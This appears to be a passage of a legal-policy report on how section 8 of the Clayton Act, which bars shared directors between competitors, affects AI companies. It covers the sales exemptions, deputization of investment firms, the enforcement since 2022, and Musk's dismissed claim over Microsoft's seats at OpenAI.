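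The percentages favor large, diversified companies. For the conglomerate in the table, 2% of total sales is $6 billion, so it could sell $5.9 billion of competing AI products, nearly 150 times the start-up's entire revenue, and still share a director with the start-up. A company that sells only AI doesn't benefit from the percentages, because all its sales may compete with those of another AI developer. Two such companies can share a director only while one of them has less than $5,440,200 in competitive sales.

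A start-up could therefore appoint a senior officer of a diversified technology company in some cases where section 8 would bar the equivalent officer of a company that specializes in AI. The technology company's code of conduct might still prevent the appointment, and the duty of loyalty would still apply.

It is unclear whether Congress considered the supply of directors when it created the exemptions. The 1990 act contains no findings or statement of purpose, and the notes in the U.S. Code describe the exemptions only as covering "insignificant competitive overlaps". They did make more people eligible to be directors. In 1953, Weinfeld held that it did not matter if the competing goods were a small percentage of what Sears and Goodrich sold, but since 1990 an interlock has been legal if the percentage of competing sales is small enough.

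### The one-year grace period

A lawful appointment can become unlawful because one of the companies grows or starts selling a new product. Section 8 lets directors and officers who were eligible when chosen keep serving for up to one year after the event that made them ineligible.

Suppose an officer of an AI developer joined a start-up's board in March 2025, when the start-up had no sales. The start-up then earned $40 million in 2026 from a product that competes with the developer's. Competitive sales are measured over the last completed fiscal year, so on the most natural reading the exemption ends when the start-up's fiscal year closes on December 31, 2026. The officer then has a one-year grace period, until the end of 2027, to give up one of the positions. If the start-up had instead appointed the officer in March 2027, the officer would have been ineligible from the start and would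 have had no grace period.

If the conglomerate with $5 billion in competitive sales sold a retail business that brought in $60 billion of its $300 billion revenue, its competitive sales would rise from 1.7% to 2.1% of the total. A director it shared with the start-up could then lose the exemption, even though neither company had sold any more AI.

It is also unclear how the grace period applies to directors who stand for election every year. It covers only directors who were eligible when elected, and section 8 has no provision for a director whom shareholders re-elect after the conflict has arisen. A cautious company would find a replacement before the next annual meeting.

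The grace period gives a start-up time to find another director, but it still loses its expert soon after its product begins to sell. Candidates who foresee this may prefer a board they could stay on.

### When a firm serves through its agents

An investment firm might send one partner to the board of an AI developer and another to the board of a competing developer. This is an investor-level interlock, in which no individual serves both companies. Whether section 8 forbids it depends on deputization, the theory that a firm itself serves as a director when someone sits on a board as its agent.

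An obvious objection to the theory is that only human beings can be directors under the laws of Delaware and many other states. The theory's supporters respond that the Clayton Act defines "person" to include corporations and associations. In a 2003 court brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a firm can therefore "serve as" a director through its representatives, even though it cannot hold the seat in its own name. The department said it had taken this position since at least 1974.

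That was the year of *United States v. Cleveland Trust*, in which the government accused a bank of sitting on the boards of competing companies through the chair of its own board and an executive vice president. The court called the theory novel and declined to decide the case without a full examination of the facts, including how much control the bank had. The bank then settled on terms that adopted the government's theory, as did a labor union in 1994 whose representatives sat on the boards of competing airlines. Because both cases ended in agreements between the parties, neither produced a ruling that the theory was correct.

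The next important case arose from a hostile takeover in which Schneider, a French industrial group, proposed eleven candidates for the board of Square D, an American maker of electrical equipment. According to Square D, all eleven were employees, officers, directors or consultants of Schneider or its subsidiaries, some of which competed with Square D. One nominee was a director of a competing subsidiary. Schneider argued that section 8 could not apply to the other ten because they were not directors or officers of a competitor. Sand (1991), in *Square D Co. v. Schneider S.A.*, let the claim proceed against all eleven. He reasoned that if the rule applied only to directors and officers, a company could evade it by giving its agents other titles. He made an exception for an agent whose only task is to complete a takeover and who has no other business relationship with the bidder.

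In *Reading v. Oaktree*, a small Manhattan cinema sued the investment firm Oaktree, which owned parts of two competing cinema chains, Loews and Regal. Oaktree's president sat on Loews's board, and another senior Oaktree executive sat on Regal's. Oaktree's lawyers argued that Congress had been worried about a single person carrying secrets between two companies. Lynch replied that colleagues can easily share what they learn in board meetings, and that supposing otherwise "verges on the silly".

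Lynch also required the cinema to show that both men served as Oaktree's deputies, carrying out the firm's will, and not in their individual capacities. Showing that they worked for Oaktree would not be enough. The Justice Department likewise said in its brief that a firm is not automatically liable because people associated with it sit on competitors' boards.

Sand and Lynch were both deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, so they assumed that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Their opinions show that the theory can get a case past its first stage in New York's federal trial courts, but not how much evidence of control a plaintiff would need to win. In an earlier case, an appeals court found bare assertions of deputization insufficient without deciding whether the theory was valid.

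Miles and colleagues believe that the evidence of control will often be strong for investment firms. A firm can instruct its partners, judge how well they steer a company and dismiss them from very well-paid jobs. They argue that the case is strongest when the firm has invested in at least one of the competing companies, and accept that it is weaker otherwise.

If courts adopt this view, one partner's seat on an AI developer's board could prevent the firm's other partners from representing it on a competitor's board. This could reduce the supply of AI-expert directors, because a firm that specializes in AI may employ several qualified people. A partner would have a better argument that she was serving as an individual if the competitor sought her out for her own expertise and her firm was not involved.

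### Nonprofits, LLCs, parents and subsidiaries

Section 8 bars a "person" from serving two competing "corporations", but it is unclear how those words apply to organizations with other legal forms. A limited liability company, or LLC, protects its owners from its debts much as a corporation does, but it is not a corporation. The Justice Department treated Oaktree, an LLC, as a person that could break the rule. The competing companies in that case, Loews and Regal, were corporations, so the case did not settle whether an LLC can be one of the two competitors.

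Section 8 has no exception for nonprofits, many of which are incorporated. But its size test refers to capital and undivided profits, terms that are hard to apply to an organization that has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits. A nonprofit that funds AI research and gives away the results might also have no competitive sales. How section 8 treats nonprofits matters for AI because OpenAI, for example, began as one and has since combined several kinds of legal entity.

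Courts disagree about whether a subsidiary's business counts under section 8 when its parent company has no competing sales of its own. A New York court held in 1966 that it does not. In 1978 a federal appeals court declined to adopt a general rule that section 8 covers parents whose subsidiaries compete, but nobody in that case had claimed that the parent controlled the subsidiary's business decisions. Sand read that decision as leaving open cases where the parent has control, and held that a subsidiary's competition may count if the parent closely controls or dictates its policies. An appeals court in California had also focused on control, although the Supreme Court later reversed its decision on other grounds.

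Miles and colleagues think courts are wrong to ignore subsidiaries, because a company could then avoid section 8 by moving its products into a separate entity. Under Sand's approach, a technology group that sets its AI subsidiary's budget and prices would probably count as a competitor of other AI developers, but a holding company that leaves the subsidiary to run itself might not.

### People whom the rule does not reach

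Section 8 applies to directors and officers, so an expert who merely owns $100 million of stock in one AI developer can join the board of another without breaking it. So can a professor whose laboratory depends on a competitor's grants. Section 8 does not mention board observers, who attend meetings but have no vote, though the antitrust agencies have argued that it can cover them.

Most researchers at AI companies are also outside the rule, because section 8 defines an officer as someone "elected or chosen by the Board of Directors". A research scientist hired by a manager is not an officer, however senior or well paid. Even a chief scientist is an officer only if the board appointed them.

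Deputization could bring some of these employees back under the rule. Suppose an AI developer invests in a competing start-up, receives the right to name a director and names one of its research scientists. Sand's opinion is broad enough to support a claim, because the developer would be placing its own employee on a competitor's board as its agent. The developer could reply that it is not a director or officer of itself, so it serves only one corporation. If the start-up had recruited the scientist itself, the claim would be much weaker, because Lynch held that a shared employer is not enough.

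The rule also applies only while a person holds both positions, so an officer who resigns from one AI developer can join a competitor's board the next day without violating section 8.

In the earlier example of 1,000 experts, 600 worked for competitors of the company seeking a director. If 20 of those 600 were directors or board-appointed officers, section 8 would bar at most those 20. It would not bar anyone whose only tie was shares or research funding. The real proportion is unknown, but AI companies employ many more researchers than officers, so section 8 probably excludes few people. Those few include the executives with the most experience of running an AI developer.

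### Companies with no sales yet

Section 8 allows an AI start-up to share directors with any competitor until its competitive sales reach $5,440,200 a year. The start-up may spend years and billions of dollars training models before it sells anything. A company that gives its chatbot away may also stay below the threshold, even with millions of users.

Miles and colleagues propose extending the rule to companies that have no revenue but could realistically compete in the future. They argue that a director who serves both an established company and a start-up can watch for the start-up to become a threat, then discourage it from entering the established company's market or arrange for the established company to buy it. By the time the start-up has enough sales for section 8 to apply, competition may already have been harmed. They also found that companies without revenue are more likely than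 others to have interlocks. A leading antitrust treatise supports a narrower change, which would apply when a director of a monopolist sits on the board of a small or emerging rival.

The argument seems to fit AI well, because developers compete to train better models long before they compete for customers, and a shared director would know both companies' research plans. If a start-up abandoned a promising method on the director's advice, the harm to competition would not appear in any sales figures.

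Courts probably cannot make this change by themselves. Miles and colleagues see a plausible argument that Congress meant section 8 to include potential competitors, but they acknowledge that a court rejected this view in 1966. Machiraju, Maw and Gao, writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle, argue that the 1990 exemptions settled the question. They say that Congress, by tying the rule to sales, excluded early competition in innovation, as well as competition to hire workers or buy supplies. The text supports them, since a corporation with no sales is below the dollar floor. On this view, even two AI developers that compete for the same researchers and chips are outside section 8 until both sell competing products, unless Congress amends the law.

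A rule against future competitors sharing directors would also be harder to apply, because it requires predicting whether a start-up will become a competitor, whereas anyone with access to the accounts can check last year's sales. Weinfeld rejected the merger test partly because it would have made courts analyze a hypothetical event, and a test of future competition has a similar weakness. AI start-ups often change their products, and a general-purpose model could eventually compete with almost any software. Under such a rule, a cautious nominating committee might exclude anyone with a position at another technology company.

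The most relevant objection is that start-ups without revenue may have the greatest need for experts from other companies. Miles and colleagues concede much of this. They write that some emerging industries may have too few real experts, so the benefits of expertise to early-stage companies could outweigh the risk to competition, and that the per se rule should perhaps be relaxed in such cases. They propose that companies notify the government before appointing a shared director, so that officials can approve some interlocks and block others. A small start-up would then have to wait for permission to fill a seat that it can now fill immediately.

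## The revival of section 8 enforcement since 2022

For most of section 8's history, the Justice Department and the FTC rarely enforced it. Since 2022, at least 21 directors have left company boards after one of the agencies objected. None of those boards belonged to an AI laboratory, but the cases show how the agencies find interlocks and what happens to the directors.

### Decades of little enforcement

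For decades, officials dealt with interlocks mostly while reviewing a merger. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Opening Remarks* (2022), Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, acknowledged that section 8 enforcement had "essentially been limited" to merger reviews.

The best-known exception involved Google and Apple. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in 2006, when Google mainly sold search advertising and Apple sold computers and music players. Apple then launched the iPhone, and Google released Android, a competing phone operating system. By 2009, the FTC was looking into the directors the two companies shared. Schmidt resigned from Apple's board that August, shortly after Google announced an operating system for personal computers as well. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, said that Schmidt would have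 had to recuse himself from more and more of Apple's board meetings. Arthur Levinson, who also sat on both boards and had formerly led the biotechnology company Genentech, left Google's board in October.

The FTC did not sue either company. Schmidt's appointment had probably looked harmless when Apple made it, but it became a problem because both companies expanded.

Another prominent resignation came in 2021, before Kanter took office. Ari Emanuel, chief executive of the entertainment group Endeavor, left the board of the concert promoter Live Nation (Sisco and Mascarenhas, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors*).

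### The Justice Department's campaign

In his April 2022 speech, Kanter told a meeting of antitrust officials that his staff would look for interlocks across the whole economy and that he would not hesitate to go to court. By October, several public companies had reportedly received formal warning letters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Justice Department Goes on the Offensive Against Board Interlocks* (2022).

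The first results came that month, when the Justice Department announced in *Directors Resign from the Boards of Five Companies* that seven directors had resigned from five boards. In March 2023, the department put the total at at least thirteen directors from ten boards. The two announcements list only twelve resignations, so the total seems to include a person who never took a seat. The investment company Brookfield had planned to name a director to the board of the insurer American Equity, but withdrew the nomination after the department raised concerns.

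The table lists these cases and the later ones that either agency announced.

| Announced | Board affected | Competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Definitive Healthcare | ZoomInfo | 1 director left |
| October 2022 | Redwire | Maxar | 1 director left |
| October 2022 | CTS | Littelfuse | 1 director left |
| October 2022 | Udemy | Skillsoft | 1 director left |
| October 2022 | SolarWinds | Dynatrace | 3 directors left |
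| March 2023 | Qualys and F5 | Each other and Sumo Logic | 1 director left both |
| March 2023 | N-able | Dynatrace and SolarWinds | 2 directors left |
| March 2023 | American Equity | American National | 1 nomination withdrawn |
| March 2023 | Sun Country Airlines | Atlas Air | 2 directors left |
| August 2023 | Nextdoor | Pinterest | 2 directors left |
| August 2023 | EQT | Quantum Energy Partners | 1 planned seat given up |
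| April 2024 | Warner Bros. Discovery | Charter | 2 directors left |
| December 2024 | Epic Games | Riot Games, owned by Tencent | 2 directors left |
| September 2025 | Sevita Health | Beacon Specialized Living | 3 directors left |

One director, perhaps the closest parallel to a sought-after AI expert, sat on the boards of Qualys, F5 and Sumo Logic, which all sold cloud security or monitoring products. The director resigned from Qualys and did not stand for re-election at F5, so both companies lost someone who knew their field.

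Several other cases concerned investment firms. One representative of the private equity firm Thoma Bravo sat on the boards of both SolarWinds and Dynatrace, but three of the firm's representatives left SolarWinds's board. Removing the shared director would have been enough if the department had objected only to that person serving on both boards, so it apparently relied on deputization and treated Thoma Bravo itself as the director. Two more Thoma Bravo representatives left N-able's board a month later.

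The department sometimes acted before an interlock existed. An investment group led by Apollo proposed buying Atlas Air while two people affiliated with Apollo sat on the board of Sun Country, which competed with Atlas in air freight. Both resigned after the department objected.

The campaign continued for the rest of Kanter's term. Two Pinterest directors left the board of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, according to the Justice Department's *Two Pinterest Directors Resign from Nextdoor Board of Directors*. In the Warner Bros. Discovery case, the media company Advance had representatives on both boards. The Justice Department said its efforts had by then affected at least two dozen companies.

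In December 2024, two directors whom the Chinese technology company Tencent had appointed left the board of the game developer Epic. According to the Justice Department's *Tencent Removes Two Directors from Epic Games* (2024), Tencent also gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers to Epic's board. Tencent held only a minority stake in Epic, and large technology companies often hold similar stakes in AI start-ups. If one of them had to give up its appointment right, the start-up could lose more than one director, because it could permanently lose access to that company's experts.

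### How the FTC used section 5

The FTC's main case involved more than a resignation. In 2022, EQT, the largest US producer of natural gas, agreed to buy two companies from the private equity firm Quantum for about $5.2 billion, roughly half of it in the form of up to 55 million EQT shares. EQT also promised to help Quantum's chief executive, or someone else Quantum chose, join its board. Quantum had other gas interests, so the FTC considered it a competitor of EQT.

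Section 8 forbids interlocks between competing corporations, but Quantum was a limited partnership. The FTC's *EQT and Quantum; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2023) said that section 8 applied to Quantum despite its legal form, and that the deal also violated section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and covers partnerships as well as corporations.

Section 5 let the FTC object to more than the board seat. The agency argued that Quantum's large shareholding alone could give it influence over EQT and access to EQT's secrets. It also objected to a joint venture through which Quantum learned where EQT planned to buy mineral rights and drill.

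Quantum and EQT agreed to a consent order, a settlement that binds the companies without a trial. Quantum had to give up the seat, sell its EQT shares and end the joint venture. For up to ten years, it also needs the FTC's permission to join the board of any of the seven largest gas producers in the region. The FTC made the order final in October 2023 and described the case as its first under section 8 in 40 years. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said companies must follow section 8 "no matter what specific corporate form their business takes", according to Mondaq's *FTC Blocks Interlocking Directorate and Makes Good on Its Commitment*.

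Because the companies settled, no court ruled on either argument. If courts accepted the section 5 argument, the FTC could challenge ties between AI developers organized as partnerships or LLCs, and even large shareholdings that carry no board seat. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, and the FTC Act largely exempts genuine nonprofits.

The FTC may also have become less willing to use section 5 this way. In January 2025, the two agencies filed their views on interlocks in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair later that month, agreed with the section 8 analysis but would have left out the section 5 argument, according to the law firm Proskauer.

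Quantum asked the FTC to cancel the order in 2025, but the FTC, under Ferguson, refused by a vote of 3-0, partly because Quantum still had obligations to meet. The FTC was willing to cancel other orders from Khan's time. In the same year, it lifted restrictions it had placed on the oil executive Scott Sheffield in an Exxon merger case, saying that the original complaint was deficient.

The FTC also brought a section 8 case in September 2025 over three people who sat on the boards of both Sevita and Beacon, which provide homes and other services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. All three left Sevita's board. The FTC urged companies to check for shared directors, including when a private equity firm invests and brings in new board members.

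### How a case runs

The agencies can find interlocks through their own monitoring, tips from the public, academic studies, or evidence from other investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. As of September 2025, companies that notified the government of a merger also had to provide information about their officers and directors. The Justice Department ended many of its announcements with a phone number for tips.

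Miles, Lemley and Van Loo discussed their academic research on interlocks with the Justice Department in 2025, and one of them reviewed the analysis with officials again in July 2026, according to *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026).

The FTC did not reveal how it discovered the Sevita interlock. It may have found the shared directors while reviewing Sevita's plan to buy a competitor's business for $835 million.

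When officials find a possible interlock, they usually contact the companies or the investment firm, sometimes by formal letter. The company can argue that the two businesses don't compete or that an exemption for small overlaps applies. It is unclear how often this works, because the agencies publicize resignations but not the inquiries they drop.

If the argument fails, or the company decides not to make it, the director leaves one of the boards. This can happen quickly. Brookfield announced in December 2022 that it would name a director to American Equity's board, and reversed the decision by early March. The Sevita case ended with resignations and a press release, without a formal proceeding or consent order. Paul, Weiss considers this typical of section 8 cases.

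The people and companies usually admit no wrongdoing. Announcements of resignations mention no fines and generally name the companies but not the directors. A director therefore loses a board seat and spends some time with lawyers, but may attract little public attention.

### What the agencies have done in 2026

As of early December, neither agency appears to have announced a section 8 resignation in 2026. In January, the FTC approved the annual update of the size thresholds. In February, the agencies sought public comment on possible new guidance about how competitors may work together, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). That guidance might clarify what information competitors can exchange, but it is not a section 8 enforcement action.

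The most relevant development for AI is a reported Justice Department investigation of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Sisco and Mascarenhas reported it in August, but the department has not confirmed it. The firm's other co-founder, Ben Horowitz, is a director of Databricks, and its partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies help businesses collect and analyze data. They compete in some areas and are partners in others, according to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026).

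Horowitz and Casado each sit on only one of the two boards, so the case would depend on deputization. Few judges have considered that theory, and Andreessen Horowitz could challenge it in court. The investigation reportedly began at about the same time as the department's review of Fivetran's merger with dbt Labs, where Casado was also a director. The department approved the merger without conditions but kept the board investigation open. Sisco and Mascarenhas's anonymous sources said the investigation could end with no action.

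Axios suggests that other venture firms are probably under similar scrutiny, because Andreessen Horowitz is being scrutinized despite its unusually strong connections in the Trump administration. This is a guess, and those connections could also make the Justice Department more likely to drop the case. Changes at the department's Antitrust Division make its plans harder to predict. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct charge of the division in mid-2026. In August, Democratic senators questioned the independence of Adam Candeub, the president's nominee to lead the division, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*.

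The food delivery company DoorDash has agreed to buy its competitor Instacart, and the deal may become another test. Partners at the venture firm Sequoia sit on both boards. As of November, the department was reportedly going to review the merger. Mark Lemley, one of the scholars who briefed the department, told Garfinkle that it was "anyone's guess" whether the government would try to block it.

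No public section 8 action by either agency has removed a director from an AI laboratory. Databricks and Fivetran sell AI and data products, but neither mainly develops frontier models, and neither has announced a resignation because of the investigation. The January 2025 filing in Musk's case concerned OpenAI but took no position on the facts. An AI laboratory could still have quietly changed its board after receiving a letter.

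### How much this deters AI experts

Law firms have mostly told clients to expect more enforcement. Proskauer predicted in May 2025 that section 8 might be an exception to the Trump administration's friendlier approach to business, and the Sevita case four months later supports that prediction. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review*, a commentary for business leaders and their lawyers, argued that scrutiny "may be intensifying". But one announced case in 2025 and one unconfirmed investigation are weak evidence of an increase, since the Justice Department alone announced nine cases between October 2022 and March 2023.

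Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to emphasize the risk of enforcement. Proskauer warns that companies cannot rely on a resignation to protect them from it. The agencies took this position in the January 2025 filing, and courts have sometimes let cases continue after a director resigned. But in most cases the Justice Department has announced since 2022, the only result was a resignation or a withdrawn nomination. Tencent also gave up its right to appoint directors to Epic's board.

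The chance of enforcement also seems low. Garfinkle reports that Miles and colleagues found 2,309 companies that shared a director with a direct competitor. The two dozen companies that the Justice Department had reached by the end of 2024 equal about 1% of that number. The comparison is rough because some of the 2,309 companies may qualify for an exemption, and some of the department's cases involved investment firms with different people on each board.

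Even a small risk may deter an AI developer's senior officers, because an outside board seat is a minor part of their career and an investigation could embarrass their employer and take up its lawyers' time. The leading developers are also easy targets, because their rivalry is well known and their sales far exceed the limits of the exemption for small overlaps. A nominating committee would have little reason to argue with the government over one candidate if it could find another.

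Partners at investment firms probably have the most reason to worry about enforcement. Thoma Bravo gave up five seats, and a partner may have to decline a board seat because a colleague sits on a competitor's board. Venture firms previously avoided such investigations, partly because many start-ups were small enough to be exempt, but AI start-ups now outgrow the exemptions quickly. Axios suggests that venture firms might respond to enforcement by taking fewer board seats. If so, start-ups would lose some directors who understand AI, including people who have never sat on the boards of two competitors.

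The revival should make almost no legal difference to a research scientist who is not an officer and whom a company recruits independently. None of the announced cases clearly involved such a person. Some scientists may still turn down seats, or never receive an offer, because a lawyer recommends avoiding anyone who works for a competitor. Overly cautious advice does the lawyer no harm, but it deprives the board of a director whom section 8 would have allowed.

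## Microsoft's seats at OpenAI and the lawsuit over them

The best-known attempt to apply section 8 to an AI laboratory was a private lawsuit by a competitor. In November 2024, Elon Musk and his AI company, xAI, claimed that Microsoft and OpenAI had formed illegal interlocks through Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton. A federal judge dismissed the claim in March 2025 because both had already left OpenAI's board, and she did not decide whether the law had allowed them to be there.

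### Who held the seats

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments in AI companies. Accounts differ on when he began to serve both. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dated his service at OpenAI from March 2018 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk's complaint put the start of the overlap a year earlier, according to the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a brief that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed in the case. On either date, Hoffman served both companies for at least five years.

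Templeton was a Microsoft vice president who handled partnerships and operations in its technology and research division. From November 2023 to July 2024 she was a non-voting board observer at OpenAI. Microsoft received the position while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, after the previous directors had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

When Microsoft gave up the seat, it told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer needed. Musk's lawyers blamed pressure from antitrust regulators. The UK's competition authority had been looking into the partnership since December 2023, and the FTC had been studying it since January 2024. Both explanations could be true, because a seat without a vote may not have been worth the regulators' attention it attracted. Gonzalez Rogers found that the plaintiffs had presented no concrete evidence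 that regulators' suspicions caused the departure.

Apple never took a similar seat. Earlier that July, Bloomberg had reported that Phil Schiller, who ran Apple's App Store, would become an observer as part of the deal to build ChatGPT into Apple's devices. After Microsoft left, OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would hold regular meetings with its partners and investors instead. Judging by their jobs, neither Templeton nor Schiller would have given OpenAI's board much technical knowledge that it lacked. But the legal questions would have been the same if Microsoft had sent a machine learning researcher.

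### Partners or competitors?

Section 8 applies only while two companies compete, and Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI changed a great deal between 2017 and 2024.

When Hoffman's two roles first overlapped, OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with nothing significant to sell. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which raised $1 billion from Microsoft as part of a deal for computing power, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk. OpenAI then began selling developers access to its models. In 2021 it released Codex, a coding model that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built into its Copilot assistant. In these years Microsoft was mainly OpenAI's investor, supplier and customer, and none of those relationships makes two companies competitors under section 8.

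The overlap between Microsoft's and OpenAI's products grew quickly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Both companies also sold businesses access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft through its cloud service and OpenAI directly. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. If the two companies became competitors only in this period, the one-year grace period probably covered him, because he would have been eligible when both boards last chose him.

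By the time Templeton became an observer, the case that Microsoft and OpenAI competed was much stronger, since both sold AI assistants to consumers and businesses. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report later in the month she left. Such a filing is useful evidence, but it does not settle the question under section 8.

Even if the companies competed, the exemption for competitive sales below 2% of a company's total might have protected them. Microsoft's revenue was about $198 billion in fiscal 2022 and $212 billion in fiscal 2023, so 2% was roughly $4 billion in either year. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had earned $9.5 billion from the OpenAI partnership by March 2025, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That total covers several years, and any part of it that OpenAI paid for computing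 power came from selling to OpenAI, not from competing with it.

The answer might therefore depend on which Microsoft products a court counted. If it counted only AI assistants and access to models, Microsoft could well have been below 2%. If it also counted Bing as a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have been far above 2%, because its search and news advertising brought in about $12 billion in fiscal 2023.

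Musk's lawyers weakened their own argument that Microsoft and OpenAI compete. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2025) alleged that the two companies had joined in a "de facto merger" and that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft." Companies that have merged no longer compete, so section 8 would not apply to them. Plaintiffs may argue inconsistent theories in the alternative, but a court would eventually have had to choose between the two theories.

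### Musk's claim and the agencies' filing

Musk filed this lawsuit in federal court in August 2024. In November, he added the section 8 claim and added Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton as defendants. He and his co-plaintiffs then asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is in progress. The injunction would have barred Microsoft and OpenAI from having interlocks and from benefiting from confidential information they had gained through them. The plaintiffs argued that the past interlocks still threatened competition.

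Hoffman was a full director of both companies, so the only hard question in the claim about him was whether they competed. The claim about Templeton was harder to make because she was an observer at OpenAI, not a director, and her title of vice president made her an officer of Microsoft under section 8 only if Microsoft's board had chosen her. The plaintiffs would have had to show that an observer can count as a director, and probably also that Microsoft had deputized her.

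OpenAI replied that the section 8 claim was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide, because neither person was still connected to its board. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission disagreed in their brief of January 10, 2025, arguing that a resignation does not by itself make a section 8 claim moot. They relied mainly on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 appeals court decision. The director in that case had resigned, decided not to seek re-election and sworn to avoid illegal directorships in the future. The court still let the case continue, because the question was whether section 8 might be violated again in any way, not only through the same interlock.

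The agencies added that an interlock can keep harming competition after it ends. A company that learned a competitor's secrets through a shared director can use them for as long as they remain sensitive. In AI, that advantage could last until the competitor releases the model it was planning.

The agencies argued that a person cannot avoid section 8 merely by being called an observer. But they claimed only that an observer "may be" a director in certain circumstances, for example when a company uses one to attend a meeting that section 8 would otherwise bar it from. They also said that whether someone acts as another company's agent depends on the facts of each case.

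They cited Sand's opinion in *Square D* and Lynch's in *Reading*. These opinions support the argument about agents better than the one about observers, because the people in both cases were directors or candidates for director. Two FTC commissioners also made a practical argument in 2020, though they relied on section 5 of the FTC Act. They wrote that observers often join confidential discussions and can push for the outcome they prefer, as quoted in the law firm Cadwalader's memo *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* (2025).

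The agencies took no position on the facts, including how to characterize the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, so their brief did not accuse Hoffman, Templeton or either company of breaking the law.

All five FTC commissioners supported the filing, but two Republicans did so with a reservation. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected to the brief's discussion of section 5. The agencies had included it because Musk was also suing under California's unfair competition law, which California courts interpret by looking to section 5. Ferguson argued that a ruling on the California law could not affect how the FTC enforces section 5, so the FTC had no direct interest in that claim. He also doubted that the brief described section 5 correctly.

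Cadwalader took the unanimous support as a sign that the agencies' position on observers would outlast the Biden administration, which ended ten days after the filing. BCLP, another law firm, called the brief a late push to expand liability. Ferguson's statement is limited evidence for Cadwalader's view. He does not discuss observers in it, and he begins by welcoming the FTC's defense of Musk's interests after what he called a "multi-year war" against Musk. Ferguson may have wanted to support Musk as much as to extend section 8.

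### Why the court dismissed the claim

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on March 4, 2025 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim. To ask a federal court for an injunction, a plaintiff must show a present injury or a real threat of one. Courts assess standing based on the situation when the claim begins and treat later changes as a question of mootness.

The distinction changes who has to prove what. A defendant who stops after being sued must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. If the conduct stopped before the suit, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to happen again or is still causing harm.

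The plaintiffs relied on *United States v. W.T. Grant*, the 1953 Supreme Court ruling that a section 8 case can continue after a director resigns if the violation might recur. The director in *Grant* had resigned just after the government sued.

Gonzalez Rogers found that a later Supreme Court decision, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), had limited this reasoning. The Court held in that case that the presumption that a defendant may resume illegal conduct can allow an existing case to continue but cannot give a plaintiff standing to start one. She also quoted *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), in which the Court explained the different burdens of proof.

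*TRW* was harder to distinguish because the FTC, like Musk, had filed its complaint after the director resigned. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that she could not use *TRW* to find standing without contradicting the later Supreme Court decisions.

The section 8 claim failed because Hoffman and Templeton had already left when Musk added it, Hoffman about 20 months earlier and Templeton four months earlier. The plaintiffs argued that the interlocks might resume, citing interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left OpenAI's board. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found this too little to show a real threat. She denied the injunction and dismissed the claim.

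She left one of the agencies' arguments largely unanswered. She discussed whether the interlocks might resume, but not whether Microsoft or OpenAI still held secrets gained through them. The plaintiffs had asked her to stop the companies from benefiting from such information. A future plaintiff with evidence that a competitor was still using such secrets might be able to show a continuing injury.

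The ruling also probably constrains the FTC less than it constrains private companies. *TRW* began as a case within the FTC, and the constitutional rules on standing apply to federal courts, not to an agency's own proceedings. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling either, because it came from a district court.

The timing of a competitor's lawsuit could now be decisive. If Musk had made the section 8 claim in June 2024, while Templeton was still an observer, her resignation in July would have raised the question of whether the claim was moot, and the defendants would have had the heavier burden. xAI had almost no chance to sue while Hoffman was on OpenAI's board, because Musk founded it in the month Hoffman left. An expert who resigns as soon as a conflict appears is therefore fairly safe from a competitor's request for an injunction, at least where courts follow this reasoning.

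### The trial and the mediation

In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers set an early trial on OpenAI's change into a for-profit business and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). Toberoff and Parkkinen still listed section 8 as the 15th of 21 claims in a new complaint that May, but this did not reverse the claim's dismissal.

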